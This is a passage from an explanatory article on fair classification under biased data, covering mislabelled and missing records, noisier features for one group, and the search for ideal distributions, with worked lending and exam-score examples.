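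Equalized odds fails the first test when labels are wrong. The 200 mislabelled repayers with good files are recorded as defaulters, so accepting them counts as a mistake, and h has a recorded false positive rate of 40% for green applicants and 20% for blue ones. To equalise the recorded rates, the lender has to make worse decisions about blue applicants, randomly refusing 7% of those with good files and accepting 27% of those with poor files, so the resulting classifier's true accuracy is only 75%.

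Missing records have the opposite effect on two of the criteria. Suppose the labels are right but four in five green repayers are missing. The rule h still has the same recorded true and false positive rates in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it violates demographic parity because it accepts 180 of the 600 recorded green applicants, or 30%, compared with 50% of blue applicants.

| Can the lender recover h? | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Missing records and wrong labels |
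|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Reweighting to equal base rates | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

In the first three rows, "yes" assumes that the inequalities hold. The table differs from the paper in one cell. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails when positives are mislabelled, but relabelling doesn't change anyone's features, so the rule h still accepts the same share of each group. It also beats the two constant rules under the same conditions as before. In the example, demographic parity leads to the same rule as equal opportunity.

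Reweighting fails when two biases cancel out in the recorded base rate. Suppose a quarter of the disadvantaged group is truly positive and the features predict this perfectly. If two thirds of the negatives are missing from the data and half of the positives are mislabelled, the recorded base rate is still a quarter. Reweighting then changes nothing, even though half of the people h accepts are now labelled negative. Any further mislabelling makes rejecting everyone in the group the most accurate rule on the weighted records.

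These results assume unlimited data and a very regular kind of noise. Sharma's (2026) thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, extends them to noise that varies with the features and to bias that changes over time. It also tests widely used fair classifiers in simulations with varying amounts of bias and finds that some do not reduce unfairness at all.

### Noisier features for one group

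A group's labels can be correct while its features are less informative than another group's. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argue that this is the main source of the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity. In their account, each person has a true ability that nobody can observe, and decisions based on it would be both accurate and fair. The decision maker sees a noisy version of that ability, such as an exam score. If the noise is worse for the disadvantaged group, its positives and negatives are harder to separate.

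They measure separability by the Chernoff information between the densities of the two labels in a group:

C = −min log ∫ p₀(x)^(1−u) p₁(x)^u dx,

where the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. The integral measures how much the densities overlap, so C is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. With balanced classes, the best rule's error rate is half the integral of the smaller density. The smaller density is never greater than p₀^(1−u)p₁^u, so the error rate is at most ½e^(−C).

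For two normal densities with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance d apart, the integral is e^(−u(1−u)d²/2). It is smallest at u = ½, so the Chernoff information C is d²/8. This is 1.125 for centres 3 apart and 2 for centres 4 apart. The corresponding upper bounds on the error rate are 16% and 7%, while the actual error rates are 6.7% and 2.3%. Chernoff information therefore ranks these two cases correctly but gives a poor estimate of the error.

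The paper's example uses these distances. Exam scores in the disadvantaged group centre on 1 for unqualified people and 4 for qualified ones, while the centres in the advantaged group are 0 and 4. All classes are balanced. The most accurate cutoffs are 2.5 and 2. (The paper prints 1.5 for the first, but the midpoint of 1 and 4 is 2.5.)

| | Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate |
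|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged group, most accurate rule | 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged group, fair rule | 2.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Equal opportunity costs the disadvantaged group 2.4 points of accuracy if the advantaged group's rule stays the same.

Dutta and colleagues then prove that there is always another population for which this fair rule is the most accurate. They replace each density in the disadvantaged group with a blend of the two recorded ones, proportional to p₀^(1−w)p₁^w, with a different w for each label. The best rule for two such blends is still a cutoff on the original likelihood ratio, and changing w moves the cutoff. In the example, a blend is a normal density centred on 1 + 3w. The qualified people stay centred on 4, and setting w to −1/3 for the unqualified people moves their centre from 1 to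 0. The two groups are then identical, and the cutoff of 2 is both fair and as accurate as possible.

Dutta and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should measure accuracy on an ideal population instead of on data that reflect bias. The argument is stronger for wrong labels than for noisy features. Recorded accuracy misstates how often a rule is right about real people when labels are wrong, but not when features are noisy and labels are correct. A college that uses the cutoff of 2 will in fact admit 15.9% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified applicants, because it sees noisy scores both when it trains the rule and when it decides whom to admit. The conflict goes away only if the college gets better information.

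### When more features help

Dutta and colleagues also prove that a new feature raises a group's Chernoff information exactly when the feature is still related to the label after accounting for the existing features. A feature that can be calculated from the existing ones therefore never helps.

Suppose the college adds an interview for the disadvantaged group. Interview scores average 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified people, also with standard deviation 1. Among people with the same label, they are independent of exam scores. The squared distance between the two labels' mean scores rises from 9 to 9 + 1 = 10, so C rises from 1.125 to 1.25. The lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and the error rate of the fair rule falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

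The gap between the groups' best true positive rates narrows only from 4.4 points to 3.4. Closing it would take new features that add 7 to the squared distance. If the college used the interview for everyone and it were equally informative for the advantaged group, the gap would be 3.7 points, because both groups would become easier to predict.

Collecting more features from a disadvantaged group may itself seem unfair. Dutta and colleagues answer that applicants usually welcome an interview as a chance to show their strengths, and that the decision maker can collect the same features from everyone. But collecting them from everyone can leave a larger gap between the groups, as the interview example shows.

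### Searching for the nearest ideal distribution

Accuracy and fairness don't conflict in many possible populations, so anyone who wants to use such a population has to choose one. Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the one nearest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new density/old density) over the new population. For example, shifting a normal density by s standard deviations gives a divergence of s²/2.

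Sharma and colleagues object that nobody knows an efficient way to solve the search problem that Dutta and colleagues pose, and that equal Chernoff information doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A small change to the earlier fully balanced population with one yes-or-no feature confirms the second point. Dutta and colleagues' theorem requires every feature value to occur with both labels, so the shares of 100% and 0% become 99% and 1%. The groups are mirror images, so the Chernoff information is 0.37 in both, but the most accurate rule has true positive rates of 99% and 60%. This rule is still fair by the theorem's standard, which compares bounds on the error rates rather than the rates themselves.

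Sharma and colleagues instead search among populations that meet their conditions for an ideal distribution, which guarantee exact fairness at every cost ratio. For a single normally distributed feature, they minimise

Σ q [(μ̃ − μ)²/(2σ²) + (σ̃² − σ²)/(2σ²) + log(σ/σ̃)],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of group and label, q is each one's share of the population, and μ̃ and σ̃ are the new mean and standard deviation. The groups need equal base rates first, which reweighing can provide.

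Changing all four combinations is hard because the sum can have several local minima. The method tries many values of γ, the ratio between the two groups' standard deviations, and solves the easier problem that remains for each value. If only the disadvantaged group changes, which the paper calls affirmative action, the problem has a single minimum, given by an exact formula. The group's new standard deviations and the new distance between its means are then γ times those of the advantaged group.

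For the exam scores, with groups of equal size, the formula reduces to 5γ² − 3γ − 1 = 0, so γ is 0.84. The standard deviation in the disadvantaged group falls from 1 to 0.84, and the centres move from 1 and 4 to 0.82 and 4.18. The divergence for the whole population is only 0.02.

But the midpoint between the new centres is still 2.5, so a college that trained its rule on this ideal population would get the cutoff it already had, and the 4.4-point gap would remain among its actual applicants. The ideal population is fair because its scores are less noisy, but training on it doesn't make the real applicants' scores less noisy.

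### Results on synthetic data and biographies

Sharma and colleagues tested the search on normally distributed populations for which they could calculate the most accurate rule exactly. In one of them, that rule's true positive rates differed by 16 points between the groups.

| Population | Lowest possible error rate | Gap in true positive rates | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
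| Original | 6% | 16 points | 0 |
| Only the disadvantaged group changed | 0% | 1 point | 0.81 |
| All four combinations changed | 1% | 3 points | 0.33 |
| Group means made equal | 7% | 18 points | 0.25 |

In theory, the gaps in the second and third rows should be exactly zero, so the gaps that remain probably come from the computation. Making the groups' means equal, a common way to adjust data, slightly increased both the error and the gap. In another population, the most accurate rule had a 6% error rate and a 16-point gap in acceptance rates. Changing all four combinations removed both the error and the gap with a divergence of 0.23, while changing only the disadvantaged group did the same with a divergence of 1.41.

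The error rates in the table are for the changed populations. They fell because the search made the labels easier to separate, so they aren't evidence that anyone could predict the original labels better. The paper proves that the rule trained on the ideal population has a gap in true positive rates of at most √(8K) on the original population, where K is the divergence between the two. But this limit exceeds 100 percentage points whenever K is above 0.125, and K is above 0.125 for every changed population described here. For the exam scores, the limit is about 42 points and the actual gap is 4.4.

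A more practical test used Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with occupation and gender. Sharma and colleagues took the language model Llama-2 7B's internal representations of each biography and calculated the means and variances they would have in an ideal distribution. They then stretched and shifted the representations to match, and trained a classifier to predict occupation. The gap in true positive rates between women and men narrowed for every occupation, and in many occupations the new method did better than two earlier ones, LEACE and MiMiC. Accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all the methods compared.

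This result is more useful than the synthetic ones because the biographies are real and accuracy hardly changed. But the method calculates a separate adjustment for each combination of occupation and gender, so someone predicting a new person's occupation doesn't know which adjustment to apply. The improvement may therefore not carry over to new biographies. An adjustment that ignores the label can't make a group's labels easier to separate, since it adds no information.

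In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted Llama-3 8B's representations to make it write more joyful film reviews. This adjustment had worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Moving part of the way towards the calculated ideal helped with horror reviews, but moving too far made the adjustment less effective.

### Whether the ideal population is the real one

An ideal population exists whether or not the data are biased, so its existence is not evidence of bias. The records in the lending example could also be correct, in which case 25% of green applicants do repay and imposing equal opportunity does lower accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. We cannot tell from the records alone whether they are correct or half of the green repayers were mislabelled.

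The lender can still compare the risks. Imposing equal opportunity raises accuracy by 15 points if the mislabelling happened and lowers it by 5 if it didn't. If these are the only two possibilities, the constraint raises expected accuracy when the probability of mislabelling is above 25%. The lender has to estimate that probability separately from the fairness calculation.

All three papers rely on an assumption that the groups are equal in some respect. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates and equally good predictions. They acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic, but point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though the groups are arrested at very different rates. Dutta and colleagues openly assume that, without the extra noise, the disadvantaged group would be as easy to predict as the advantaged one. They add that the target should rise if new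 features make the advantaged group easier to predict too.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest measuring bias in data by its distance to the nearest ideal distribution. But this distance is also positive for accurate data about groups that differ. The original population of credit bands, for example, isn't ideal because the base rates are 50% and 37.5%. The distance would be the same whether these rates were correct or the result of bad record-keeping.

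Whether imposing equal opportunity recovers the most accurate rule also depends on which applicants were mislabelled. In the lending example, the lender mislabelled 250 green repayers, 200 with good files and 50 with poor ones. If all 250 had had good files, the most accurate rule would have a recorded true positive rate of 150/250, or 60%, for green applicants and 80% for blue ones. The rule would then violate equal opportunity on the records, so imposing that criterion would no longer recover it.

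### Evidence from outside the data

**An audit of the labels** is the most direct test. In the example, a third of the 750 green applicants recorded as defaulters had repaid. If the lender checked the payment histories of 100 of them at random, it should find about 33 mistakes, give or take 9. If the records were correct, it would find none. The lender should check blue records in the same way, and compare mistakes among good and poor files to see whether the mistakes are related to the features.

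**A better measure of the outcome** can help when the original label is only a proxy for it. Arrest records depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends, so surveys that ask people about their own offending could show whether groups with different arrest rates also offend at different rates.

**Outcomes for people who were refused** can reveal missing positives. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down and compare how many repay with what its scores predict.

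Adding new features can test whether one group's features are noisier. If an interview greatly improves predictions for the disadvantaged group but hardly changes them for the advantaged one, the exam was probably a worse measure for the disadvantaged group. If nothing the college tries improves predictions, the noise may be in the outcomes, in which case there is no better-measured population to aim for.

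When such checks show that the records are accurate, adjusting them only moves errors from one set of people to another. If the green records in the lending example are correct, accepting the 500 green applicants with good files gives loans to 200 people who will repay and 300 who will default. In the exam example, lowering the cutoff from 2.5 to 2 reduces the number of qualified people refused in the disadvantaged group from 67 to 23 per thousand, but raises the number of unqualified people accepted from 67 to 159. A college may decide that this is worth it because wrongly refusing someone does more harm than wrongly admitting them. It should then give that reason and report the lower accuracy, since its applicants don't come from the ideal population.
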